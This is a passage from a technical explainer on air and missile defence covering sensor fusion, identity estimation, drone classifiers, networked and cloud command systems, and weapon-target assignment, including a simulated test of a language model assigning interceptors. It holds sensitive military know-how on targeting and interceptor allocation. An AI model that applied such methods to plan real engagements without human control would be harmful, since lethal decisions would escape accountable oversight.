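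Such overlap is hard to avoid in a network. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists four causes: the units may have started from the same estimate, observed the same things, assumed the same kind of motion, or relayed each other's reports. In *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, Graf (2026) warns that independence routinely fails when several machines pool their estimates. Detecting the connection between two sensors requires pairing their errors from the same moments. Comparing the general pattern of each sensor's errors isn't enough. Graf shows that independent sensors can have identical error patterns, and that sensors whose main errors point in perpendicular directions can be strongly correlated.

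Covariance intersection is a cautious way to combine tracks when nobody knows how much they overlap. It splits a fixed total weight between the reports instead of adding their full weights:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

position = P × (w × position₁/P₁ + (1 − w) × position₂/P₂)

Here w lies between 0 and 1, and the software chooses the value that minimises the combined error. For the 50-metre report and its copy, every value of w gives 50 metres, which is correct. For the independent sensors with errors of 100 and 50 metres, the software gives all the weight to the better one and gets 50 metres, although the full calculation would have given 45. *State Estimation* (2026) describes this as the method's drawback, because treating all the data as totally correlated makes its estimates pessimistic when the sources contain independent information.

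Covariance intersection is more useful in two dimensions. Suppose two radars view an aircraft from directions at right angles. Each has an error of 20 metres in distance and 200 metres sideways, so each is accurate in the direction where the other is poor. Covariance intersection gives an error of 28 metres in both directions, compared with 20 metres if the radars' errors are assumed to be independent.

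Li and colleagues tested the methods on simulated tracks, raising the correlation between the tracks' errors while keeping the size of each track's own error fixed. As the correlation rose, fusion that assumed independence became increasingly overconfident. With covariance intersection, the 95% region always contained the truth at least 95% of the time. A plain average of the tracks and their stated errors was about as cautious.

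Units that can coordinate more closely can avoid the loss of accuracy. Gammelli and colleagues describe two drones that send a ground station only the information they have gained since the last shared estimate. The station adds these gains together and gets exactly the result it would have calculated from the raw measurements. This works only while the drones and the station all use the same shared estimate. Covariance intersection doesn't require this, but its guarantee holds only if each unit reports its own error realistically. Covariance intersection also cannot correct a misaligned radar or separate two aircraft that the software has wrongly matched.

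### From a track to an identity

An identity is an estimate too. One way to calculate it is with odds:

odds after = odds before × ratio for indication A × ratio for indication B

An indication's likelihood ratio is how many times as likely it is if the object is hostile as if it is not. In a made-up case, the odds that an object is hostile start at 1 to 100. The object is diving steeply and is outside the safe corridor, and each of these indications has a ratio of 20. If they are independent, multiplying the odds by both ratios gives 400 to 100, a probability of 80%.

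But both indications come from the same track. If the position outside the corridor adds no information beyond the dive, only one factor of 20 should count, and the probability is 17%. If the track itself is wrong, perhaps because the software has joined detections from two aircraft, the apparent dive and position both result from that mistake, and neither is evidence about the real aircraft. The correct probability is then still about 1%, but the display shows 80%.

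A points system such as the one in the early Patriot can count one tracking error several times if it awards separate points for speed, altitude and position, all taken from the same track. An IFF check may not be independent either. If the track is in the wrong place, the software may look for the reply there and find none, or attach the reply to a different track. Three warnings that agree look like strong confirmation to a crew, even when they all result from the same error.

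IFF also fails on its own. The Defense Science Board found that the military system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it already had in many exercises. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot fire units, so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If we assume two million observations purely for illustration, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would leave a friendly aircraft unidentified 20 times. By comparison, there were nine engagements of ballistic missiles during the war. Before considering any other evidence, an observed object was therefore far more likely to be friendly, but software set up for a dense missile attack is built on a very different assumption.

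Identity labels can also go out of date, because a label stays on a track until new evidence or an operator changes it. After a track swap or interruption, the label may describe an aircraft that the track no longer follows. A new IFF check can reveal the error, and so can a display that shows when and how the software last confirmed the identity. Without this information, an old "friend" label looks as reliable as a new one.

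### Decoys and false signals

An enemy can deliberately distort the air picture. A decoy imitates some feature of a real weapon, false radio signals can create or alter reports, and jamming hides weak radar echoes in noise.

Using different kinds of sensor makes deception harder. An object that returns the right echo may have the wrong temperature or sound, and a false radar signal leaves nothing for a camera to find. Much then depends on how the defence handles disagreement. Suppose two sensors each detect 90% of real objects, each give a false alarm in 1% of checks, and make their errors independently:

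| Rule | Real objects detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 90% | 1% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.01% |
| Either is enough | 99% | About 2% |

Requiring both sensors to agree removes almost all false alarms, but the defence misses twice as many real objects, and an attacker who blinds one sensor prevents any confirmation. Accepting a report from either sensor leaves the defence open to an attacker who can deceive just one. Waiting for agreement takes about 12 seconds in the simulated defence described earlier. Thakur argues that commanders need to decide in advance how their forces will resolve conflicting tracks. During an attack there may be no time to compare the evidence, and two units that follow different rules could act on different air pictures.

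### How well learned classifiers do

Recent research systems often identify objects with a learned classifier, a program that finds patterns in labelled examples. The classifier in *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) distinguishes three types of target by how their radar echoes spread out over distance. Its accuracy stayed close to 90% with jamming ten times as strong as the echo, and fell to about 76% when noise as strong as the jamming was added. That is still well above the third that guessing would get right if the three types were equally common.

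A program that can only choose from a fixed list of drones will give an unknown drone the name of a known one, as *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes. *JointHRRP-Net* added a step for rejecting unknown targets. If one known and one unknown target are picked at random, its scores correctly show which is which 90.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. That would still leave many errors in a crowded sky.

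Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, tried to sort unknown drones into types using passive radar, which detects echoes of signals sent out by other transmitters, in this case 5G phone masts. They scored the groupings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Adding artificial training examples from a standard generator cut the score from 0.97 to 0.01, while a generator that took account of the physics of drone echoes kept it at 0.97. In a separate test with two unknown types, the standard generator led to a score of 0.07 and the physics-based one to 0.92. Classifiers of this kind can therefore work well or barely better than chance depending on a training choice that a crew would not see. Sorting unknown drones into groups also does not show whose they are.

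High accuracy in a published test may not survive in the field at all. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, studied programs that identify drones by their radio signals. Researchers often cut a few long recordings into short pieces and divide the pieces at random between training and testing. The program can then succeed by recognising the background of a recording instead of the drone. On a public collection of recordings, a program telling two drone models apart scored 0.74 when Shulman divided the pieces at random. When he tested it only on whole recordings that it had not met in training, the score fell to 0.46, which is about chance. (The score, called macro-F1, averages over the models and penalises both missed and false identifications.)

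The usable data had only four recordings of each drone model, so the 0.46 gives little indication of how good a classifier could become with more varied training. It is still a strong reason to distrust accuracy figures from tests that mix pieces of the same recording. Shulman also made artificial data on which no program could correctly classify more than about 65% of new cases, yet the flawed test reported up to 100%. In the stricter test on real recordings, classifiers were hardly worse at detecting whether a drone was present, but the collection had only one recording without a drone, so even that test could not rule out the same flaw.

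Other conditions also differ between laboratory and field. Work summarised in *Curated Wireless Datasets for Aerial Network Research* (2025) found that detection and classification get worse as a drone flies away and its signal weakens, but it did not include interference from the surroundings. The detector in *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) assumes one dominant signal, so several transmitters at once may degrade it. The paper also found that accuracy on stored data was not enough to choose a good network, because some networks gave unstable results on a live stream. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of programs that recognise targets in radar images, lists jamming and inputs deliberately altered to mislead the program among the conditions these programs should withstand. The jamming results above show how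 far one system meets part of this requirement.

These errors matter more once the classifier's output enters the fusion calculation. If a classifier is right 95% of the time for both hostile and friendly drones, a "hostile" result multiplies the odds that the drone is hostile by 95/5 = 19. Starting from odds of 1 to 10, the probability rises from 9% to 66%. If the classifier does no better than chance on an unfamiliar drone model, its result should leave the probability at 9%. The software will still show 66% unless someone has measured the classifier's accuracy on that model and entered it.

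### When sharing helps and when it spreads a mistake

Fusion reduces mistakes when the sensors' errors are independent, their detections come from the same object and the error estimates are realistic. It can also expose a faulty sensor. Gammelli and colleagues recommend recording how far each sensor's detections fall from the predictions and giving a sensor less weight when the gaps become too large. In their example, rain spoils a car's camera images while the radar still works, so the software relies on the radar until the rain stops. This check requires a second source, because if a track depends entirely on one misaligned radar, the predictions have the same offset as the detections and the gaps look normal.

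Without shared sensor data, a unit's errors may go uncorrected. The Defense Science Board said a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Its closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. Before the two shoot-downs of 2003, Patriot batteries had classified the friendly aircraft as missiles. A reliable track from another sensor might have contradicted these classifications if it had reached the crews in time.

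In a shared air picture, one radar's false track or one operator's wrong label appears on every connected display, and each copy looks like independent confirmation. A crew that calls a neighbouring unit to check a target may hear its own track read back. The call is a useful check only if the crew knows which sensors measured the object and whether the neighbour's label is based on a separate observation. Fused tracks often arrive without this information, so the network would have to send it with the position and display it simply enough to read in a few seconds.

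## Running air defence over a network and in the cloud

An early Patriot battery could fire only at targets that its own radar was tracking. If the radar broke down or faced the wrong way, the launchers were useless. On a network, a battery can fire at a target that another unit's radar is tracking, even if its own radar has never detected it.

The main benefit of networking radars is that it gives the crew more time. Suppose a cruise missile flies at 250 metres per second, 50 metres above the ground. A radar 20 metres up first detects it about 47.5 km away, 190 seconds before it arrives. A second radar, 40 km further out along the missile's path, would detect it 160 seconds earlier. The crew then has 350 seconds instead of 190, so a one-second network delay in delivering the track hardly matters.

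Only some sensors can guide a missile. Microphones are too imprecise, and a surveillance radar that turns once every five seconds supplies no new measurements between sweeps, however fast the network is. Registration, or aligning the sensors with one another, also matters more on a network, because a misaligned radar can send another unit's interceptor to the wrong place.

In air defence, "the cloud" usually means shared servers that many units reach over a network. The servers combine reports from a whole region or continent into one picture. The computers that steer radar beams and guide interceptors normally stay with the battery, the ship or a nearby command post.

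### How much delay each job can tolerate

For example, a radar might detect a target flying at 2 km per second. The radar turns the echo into a position, adds the time of measurement and sends the report by radio. A server matches the report to a track, predicts where the target is now and calculates where an interceptor could meet it. The server sends the result back to the battery, which passes it to a launcher. The table gives illustrative round numbers for three possible server locations.

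| Step | Server at the battery | Server 1,000 km away, by cable | Distant server, by high-orbit satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar produces the report | 50 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Radio link from the radar | 20 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Journey to the server | 0 | 10 ms | 250 ms |
| Matching and calculation | 50 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Journey back | 0 | 10 ms | 250 ms |
| Radio link to the launcher | 20 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms |
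| Total | 0.14 s | 0.16 s | 0.64 s |
| Target moves | 280 m | 320 m | 1,280 m |

Distance alone adds little delay, because light crosses 1,000 km of optical fibre in five milliseconds. A link through a geostationary satellite is slower because the satellite is about 36,000 km up. A person who takes seven seconds to approve a shot adds more than ten times as much delay as the satellite link.

Interruptions are a bigger problem than distance. If jamming destroys one message and the sender waits a second before trying again, the cable route takes 1.16 seconds instead of 0.16. A fire-control computer has to work even with the worst likely delay, which is hard to predict on a long route through other people's equipment.

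If each report carries an accurate time, software can correct for much of the delay by predicting where the target is now, which leaves only the movement it could not foresee. If the target accelerates sideways at *a* for *t* seconds, that error is ½*at*². For a hard turn at 10 g, the results are:

| Age of the report | Target moves | Error after an unforeseen 10 g turn | Work that can tolerate the delay |
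|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 200 m | 0.5 m | Guiding an interceptor |
| 1 s | 2 km | 49 m | Cueing a radar, choosing a battery |
| 5 s | 10 km | 1.2 km | Regional warning, alerting fighters |

A radar beam one degree wide is about 1.7 km across at a distance of 100 km. If the target position sent to the radar is 49 metres off, the beam still covers the target, but an error of 1.2 km may force the radar to search the surrounding area. Guiding a missile leaves much less room for error. Older Patriot missiles depend on steering corrections from the ground, so any delay in getting those corrections to the missile affects its aim. An interceptor with its own radar depends less on the ground near the end of its flight, but the network still has to bring it close enough to find the target.

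A remote server can therefore maintain the wide-area picture and recommend which battery should fire. It could also calculate a launch if the link is good. The main reason to keep fire control local is that the link may be bad.

### The US Army's network and its Polish deployment

In the US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), soldiers direct both sensors and engagements from operations centres. Interface kits connect existing Patriot and Sentinel radars and Patriot launchers to the network, and radio relays extend its reach, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The Army calls the principle "any-sensor, best-weapon".

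Newer equipment can also join the network. In August 2025 the Army's latest air defence radar tracked and classified a target through IBCS (Ames, 2025, *Army Successfully Demonstrates LTAMDS 360° Engagement Capability at White Sands Missile Range*). The Army also plans platoons with four launchers of a different type, a Sentinel radar and an IBCS operations centre, according to DOT&E.

Northrop Grumman, which makes IBCS, says the system gives crews "more time to assess and respond to threats" (*Poland Declares IBCS Fully Combat-Ready*, 2025). The cruise missile example shows how that can be true, but the extra time depends on where the radars are, because a second radar beside the first would add no warning against a low-flying missile.

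IBCS has done well in flight tests. During its initial operational test, the Army intercepted a ballistic missile in one flight test and two cruise missiles under heavy electronic attack in another, according to the manufacturer's account in Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman Details Two New Successful IBCS Flight Tests During IOT&E*. Pierce (2025) reported in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* that on 2 October 2025 an Army battalion used IBCS against two manoeuvring cruise missiles and hit each with the first interceptor. Two hits are a small sample, since a defence that stopped only half of such targets would still hit both in one test out of four.

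A test range cannot stage large attacks, so testers have to simulate them. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* found a 2023 test campaign inadequate for judging effectiveness because the models of the new radar were immature. Faults in the simulation tools then delayed the next test, which began in June 2025. The Army could not fix all the faults, so DOT&E put off its assessment until at least early 2026 and planned to publish it only in a classified report. The test was also meant to show whether the Army had corrected deficiencies found earlier.

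Poland bought IBCS in 2018 and declared a basic capability in 2023 and an initial one in 2024. In September 2025, Ames reported a live firing at Ustka on the Baltic coast but did not give the number of targets or hits (*Republic of Poland's NAREW Program Successfully Conducts Live-Fire Test*, 2025). Poland declared full operational capability in December, according to the U.S. Army's *Republic of Poland declares Full Operational Capability of IBCS-enabled PATRIOT AMD system* (2025). Poland set its own milestones for that declaration, so the declaration is weaker evidence than an independent test. The deployment is still small. Defence24 counted 16 launchers in two batteries, and six more batteries, with 48 launchers, are due in 2026 and 2027.

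### North America's cloud system and Golden Dome

The clearest use of the cloud is at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches North American airspace. Its operators used to consult separate screens for different sensors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Cloud-Based Command and Control system brings the data together, and NORAD says it uses machine learning to help people follow the situation.

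The US Air Force began replacing the older systems in October 2023, starting with the eastern sector, and had delivered the new system to every NORAD air defence sector by September 2024 (DefenseScoop (2024)). The new system was Canada's first use of a classified cloud technology, according to BayToday. Operators in the western US sector have tested a later version in simulated and live missions for both peacetime and wartime defence (Western Air Defense Sector's *WADS rolls out new cloud-based command and control system*).

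A controller who has to identify an unknown aircraft and send fighters to meet it usually has minutes to act, so a track that is a few seconds old is still useful. Servers that do this job well might still be unable to guide an interceptor.

Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, needs a command system that will connect existing ones. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, calls this system a "glue layer" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*). Six companies were working on it in January 2026, and nine by August. The Pentagon wants a first operational capability by the summer of 2028 and the full system in 2035.

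By August 2026 the Golden Dome programme had held two large tests, including one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said they were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the largest distances the programme had tried (DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026)). AFCEA's *Golden Dome for America Invites Industry Partnerships* describes both as live-fire exercises. According to Aerospace America, Guetlein called one the most complex integrated missile defence test the country had run, but did not identify the equipment.

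Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a directed-energy system had autonomously stopped drones and cruise missiles in the first test, according to O Popular. The word "autonomously" leaves open whether a person had authorised the shots. In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command system had "passed with flying colors", though few details are public (DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026)). Outsiders cannot tell how hard the tests were without knowing the number of targets, the delays or the failures. The results matter beyond the United States because the command system could later move to American forces overseas, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*.

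### Networks in combat

India's Akashteer connects army radars, control rooms and guns. It also exchanges data with the air force's network, IACCS, and the navy's, Trigun. The Indian government credits Akashteer with stopping "every inbound projectile" during Pakistan's attack on the night of 9 May 2025 (Press Information Bureau's *Akashteer*). Its manufacturer, Bharat Electronics, said the system had performed better than its users expected (The Hitavada's *BEL's Akashteer proves its mettle*).

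These claims are hard to check. The government's account omits how many weapons Pakistan launched, how many tracks Akashteer handled and whether any engagement failed. DefStrat describes a different system, IACCS, as the main decision-making node, which allocated threats and suggested interceptors. It puts the number of Akashteer units in early 2025 at just over 100 of a planned 455. In another document, the Press Information Bureau itself credits IACCS with coordinating air assets in real time. India's defences may have performed very well, but that would not show how much Akashteer contributed.

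Ukraine has built its air picture from Soviet-era, Western and home-made sensors. Its crews can follow radar tracks on tablets through a program called Virazh-Planshet, and acoustic sensors help to locate low-flying drones. This suits mobile fire teams, because a team with a machine gun mainly needs to know where to drive and which way to look. High interception rates against drones are consistent with a useful network, but they also depend on the number of teams and interceptor drones. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* says the office has no access to the US Army's data on how Patriot performed in Ukraine.

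The United States used a wider network, C2BMC, to help defend Israel and other countries against Iran. Lieutenant General Collins said in a 2026 statement to Congress that it had connected Patriot with two longer-range defences, the ship-based Aegis and the land-based THAAD. DOT&E agrees that C2BMC relayed threat information between units in demanding conditions, but still lists coordinating engagements between different systems among the five main challenges. Sharing a missile's track is easier than keeping two batteries from firing at the same missile while another gets through.

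### How a network can fail

Each link added to the network is another part that can fail. If a shot depends on five links and computers, and each works 99% of the time, all five work at once only 95% of the time. A second, completely separate route would raise the figure to almost 99.8%. But if both routes use the same relay or radio band, one strike or one jammer can cut both.

A link can also work badly without breaking. In March 2025 the US cruiser *Chosin* and the destroyer *Mustin* tracked targets together over the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships share radar data. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reported that the exercise revealed performance problems in both the network and the ships' Aegis combat system.

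An intruder could do more harm than a jammer by adding false tracks, deleting real ones or changing a track's identity. Guetlein said attackers began hacking Golden Dome's contractors on 20 July 2025, two days after his confirmation as director. He did not say that anyone had entered the command system, but stolen designs could make it easier to attack later. The existing US missile defence network, parts of which Golden Dome will use, has many points of entry. DOT&E found that nobody had rigorously tested the whole network against cyberattack in realistic conditions, although testers had attacked individual parts. Testing parts separately can miss a weakness in the connection between them, such as the link between a radar and a command system.

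Software updates are another shared weakness. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An air defence network that updated every battery at once could fail in the same way. Delaying updates is also dangerous. In February 1991 a timing error caused a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia to look for an incoming Scud in the wrong place, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. The Army had already corrected the software, but the new version arrived the day after the attack.

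A sensible compromise is to update a few units first and let every unit return to the previous version. Neighbouring batteries will then sometimes run different software, so somebody has to test whether the versions work together. Wartime pressure makes this testing harder. DOT&E noted that the Missile Defense Agency was changing THAAD's software in response to real attacks, and called for proper operational testing of those updates.

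Commercial services bring risks that an armed force cannot fully control. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian military also used. In July 2025 a software failure interrupted the Starlink satellite service for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units lost their connections.

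The 2026 war with Iran showed that servers are also physical targets. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). The attacks cut off banking and payment services (Kahn, 2026), as well as ride sharing, food delivery and business software (*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*).

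Cloud companies guard against such losses by dividing a region into zones, groups of data centres that are supposed to fail independently. The strikes took two of the UAE region's three zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. If each zone were down 0.1% of the time, independently and at random, two or more would be down together for less than two minutes a year. This estimate is of little use against an enemy who can choose to hit several zones on the same day.

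There is no public evidence that the strikes damaged anyone's air defence. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, but it did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. Military systems may run on separate, better protected servers. Still, if an air picture depends on a particular data centre, that centre is one more target the defence has to protect.

Moving servers abroad can help protect them from missiles. In February 2023 Ukraine's government allowed Delta, its military's digital battlefield map, to use cloud servers outside the country, partly for this reason. An extra 2,000 km of cable adds only about 10 milliseconds of delay, but using servers abroad makes the system dependent on the cables and satellites that connect the country to them.

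### Falling back to local operation

A battery can keep fighting without the network if its radar, fire-control computer and launchers can work together on their own. It also needs local copies of the safe corridors, the IFF codes and the rules on when it may fire. The planned US platoon with its own radar and operations centre has the basic equipment for this, unlike a launcher that relies on a distant radar for every target.

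When a battery loses contact with the network, the last picture it received soon becomes useless. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second moves 15 km in a minute, so the battery has to find it again with its own radar and decide whether it is the same aircraft. If it cannot tell, the network's "friend" label no longer helps. Commanders have to decide beforehand whether a battery that loses contact may keep firing under the old rules or may fire only in self-defence. Stricter rules protect friendly aircraft but may let an attacker through.

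When the network fails, people at the battery often gain formal control, because headquarters can no longer choose their target or stop their shot, but they may have less chance to use it. In the cruise missile example, losing the forward radar cuts the warning from 350 seconds to 190. The crew has to make more of the decisions with less information and in about half the time, and it may switch to automatic fire to keep up. Having sole control over the decision to fire did not help the crew of the isolated Patriot battery that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 to make a better decision.

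Local operation can be safer when the network is the source of the error. If an intruder or a misaligned radar has put a false track on every screen, the battery's own radar provides independent evidence. Knowing when to switch is difficult because false tracks can look normal, whereas crews quickly notice a dead link when the tracks stop updating. A display that lets the crew compare each network track with what their own radar detects can give them a reason to disconnect before they fire.

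## Ranking threats and assigning interceptors in a mass attack

In a large attack, a defence may not have enough interceptors or people to deal with every target, even if its tracks are accurate and its network is working. It then has to choose which targets to shoot at and how many interceptors to fire at each. Threat evaluation gives every track a score, and weapon assignment uses the scores to share out the interceptors.

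### Turning a track into a score

The track gives the object's speed, heading and altitude, which the software uses to predict where and when it will hit. A classifier or an operator adds the type of object, which suggests what warhead it carries. Commanders have already set a value for each place it might hit.

The simplest meaningful score for a threat is its expected damage, which is the chance of a hit multiplied by the value of what is hit. If a missile has a 60% chance of hitting a power station worth 10 points and will otherwise land in a field, its score is 6. Time to impact matters less for how much damage the missile would do than for when the defence must fire.

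Many scoring methods rank targets by a weighted sum of urgency and the value of what each target threatens, so a small change in the weights can change the order. Suppose target A scores 0.9 for urgency and 0.4 for value, while target B scores 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, B ranks first by 0.70 to 0.65. If urgency gets 60% of the weight, A ranks first by 0.70 to 0.66.

Sahni and Das (2026), in *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, scored nine kinds of attacker for a simulated air defence that ran without human intervention. The six inputs were range, speed, altitude, angle of attack, lethality and intent. Each input is sorted into overlapping categories, so a target's range might count as 70% "close" and 30% "medium". One rule rates a close, fast, low-flying fighter on a strike mission as a high threat. For each rule, the software multiplies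 together how well the target fits each part. It then averages the threat ratings from all the rules, giving more weight to the rules that fit best.

An expert sets the weights by comparing the inputs in pairs, which takes 15 judgements for six inputs. The last step scores each target by how close it comes to an imaginary target with the most threatening value on every input. The ballistic missile scored highest, at 0.62 out of 1. The next four (a bomber, a cruise missile, a group of fighters and a group of bombers) all scored between 0.397 and 0.406, so a slight change in the weights could reorder them.

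The published ranking also depends on a mistake. The method should compare each target with the highest and lowest values among all the targets, but the printed figures compare each target with its own highest and lowest values. With the same inputs and weights, the standard calculation moves the ballistic missile from first place to last, because the missile has the lowest value for angle of attack, which carries 38% of the weight. The weights are doubtful too. Intent gets less than 1%, although the paper's own pairwise judgements imply about 18%. An operator who saw only the final list could not notice either problem.

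A model can instead learn the weights from examples. Real attacks with known outcomes are scarce, so the examples often come from simulations or, as in Sahni and Das's study, from rules that experts wrote. A model trained on examples from those rules mostly reproduces the experts' opinions.

### The assignment problem

Once each threat has a value, the software looks for the assignment that leaves the smallest expected loss:

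minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here j numbers the threats and i the interceptors. Vⱼ is the expected damage if threat j gets through, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that interceptor i destroys threat j. The software chooses xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if interceptor i goes to threat j and 0 otherwise. Πᵢ multiplies the chances that each interceptor sent to a threat misses, which gives the chance that the threat survives. Σⱼ adds up the losses from all the threats. Each interceptor can go to only one threat.

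Vⱼ has to be an amount of damage for this to work. A ranking score such as Sahni and Das's cannot be used here, because a target that scores 0.6 does not necessarily threaten twice as much damage as one that scores 0.3.

Suppose two threats are worth 10 and 4, and the defence has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a kill:

| On the first threat | On the second threat | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
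| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 4 = 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.09 = 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 4 × 0.027 = 10.11 |

Each further interceptor sent to the same threat saves less than the one before. On the first threat, the first interceptor saves 7 points, the second 2.1 and the third 0.63. The third interceptor is therefore much more useful against the second threat, where it would save 2.8 points.

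The formula treats misses as independent, but two interceptors that follow the same faulty track will probably both miss. If the second always misses when the first does, it adds nothing, and the expected loss for the best assignment in the table is 4.2 instead of 2.1.

People also have to decide what the software should minimise. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) describes several options, including one that adds the cost of the interceptors to the expected loss. If each interceptor in the example costs 2.5 points, the defence fires one at each threat and keeps the third, because firing it would reduce the expected loss by only 2.1 points.

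Another version sets a minimum chance of destroying a particular threat. If commanders demand 95% for the first threat, two interceptors, which give 91%, are not enough. All three must go to that threat, which doubles the expected loss to 4.27. A third version maximises the chance of destroying all the threats, regardless of their values. By that measure, two-and-one and one-and-two are equally good, at 64% each.

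### Solving large cases

When interceptors are interchangeable, the software can find the best assignment by sending each one in turn to the threat where it prevents the most expected loss. When they differ, this method can give a much worse result than the best assignment. Suppose two threats would each cause a loss of 10 if not stopped. Interceptor A has a 90% chance of stopping the first and an 80% chance of stopping the second, while interceptor B has chances of 80% and 10%. The method sends A to the first threat because that gives the largest immediate saving. B then saves most against the second, and the total expected loss is 10. Sending A to the second threat and B to the first reduces the expected loss to 4.

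Checking every way to assign interceptors to threats soon becomes impossible as their numbers grow. Twenty different interceptors and 20 threats allow about 10²⁶ assignments, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than three billion years. The problem belongs to a class called NP-complete, for which nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

Approximate methods either start from a reasonable assignment and improve it by swapping interceptors, or replace the curved loss function with short straight lines that standard software can handle. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) presents an exact method that solved in seconds problems that had previously taken hours. The method could handle cases with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop.

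The method treats each possible set of interceptors for one threat as a package. It starts with a few good packages and finds the best mix of them, at first allowing fractions such as half a package. From this mix, the software calculates how valuable each interceptor would be against other threats, and it uses these values to look for a new package that would lower the total loss. When no such package is left, it removes any remaining fractions by trying the alternatives in turn and discarding those that cannot improve on the best answer so far.

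Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues tested this approach on an ordinary desktop computer in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026). With 400 weapons and 400 targets, it took about half a second. A straight-line approximation took 0.9 seconds and came within 0.01% of the same loss, but it needed 25 seconds without a good starting assignment. The largest case, with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets, took about three minutes. A smaller case with 7,500 weapons and 5,000 targets took almost 20 minutes, so the number of targets alone does not determine the difficulty. For a battery with a few dozen interceptors, calculation time matters much less than the accuracy of the values and kill probabilities.

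### Firing in rounds

An assignment goes out of date as soon as an interceptor hits or misses, so the software can plan several rounds, fire only the first, check which targets survived and recalculate. In simulations by Pytlak and colleagues with 400 weapons and 400 targets, about 40 targets survived whether the weapons were fired in three such rounds or all at once, but using three rounds cut the total value of the surviving targets by almost half. With twice as many weapons as targets, no targets survived the three rounds.

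Firing in rounds brought no clear improvement when 20 weapons faced 80 targets. Every weapon already had a fresh and valuable target, so waiting to see the results gained little. The simulations also assumed that no new targets appeared, that the defence knew exactly what it had hit, and that there was time for three rounds. There may not be time for two against a fast, low missile. Pytlak and colleagues say that finding a method that properly plans for random events is an open problem.

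*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) describes a defence in which interceptors pursue the attackers. At each decision step, its method scores how critical each attacker is and considers only the pairings in which the interceptor can reach the attacker before the next step.

Attackers may also react to the assignment. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026) simulated defending drones that planned for an enemy swarm choosing its best response. When the intruders could evade, this raised the estimated chance of a successful defence to 96.8%, from 94.6% when the defenders planned only their own movements. That is about 41% fewer failures, a substantial gain if real swarms behave like the simulated one.

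### A language model as the assigner

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to assign interceptors to targets. They considered fixed weights for distance, timing and priority "brittle" because the right balance changes with the situation. In their simulation, ten interceptors faced ten attackers heading for three protected places. The model received a table of distances, closing speeds and times to impact, together with the previous assignment, and returned a list giving each interceptor a target. Software checked the list's format and prompted the model again if the list was faulty. After repeated errors, the software used a conventional solver instead.

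The interceptors stopped all ten attackers, and the model took one or two seconds to produce each answer. Conventional methods did about as well, so the test gives no reason to expect better results from the model. The evidence that it matched them is also weak, because a conventional method could supply the first assignment and the model, which was instructed to avoid unnecessary changes, kept the same assignment throughout. Part of its success may have come from keeping an assignment that was already good. The attackers also took no evasive action.

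People still had to set priorities for the language model. Its instructions included a threat level for each attacker, a priority for each protected place (such as 0.9, 0.6 or 0.4), and a preference for short distances and urgent targets. An engineer can look up how much weight a conventional solver gives each of these factors, but not how much the language model gives them.

### When 100 drones arrive

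A crew has time to decide on each shot against a single slow drone, but a swarm can require more decisions than the crew has time to make. Suppose 100 drones arrive within ten minutes, one every six seconds, and an operator takes 20 seconds to check each drone and approve a shot. The operator can approve only 30 shots in those ten minutes, which leaves 70 drones unchecked.

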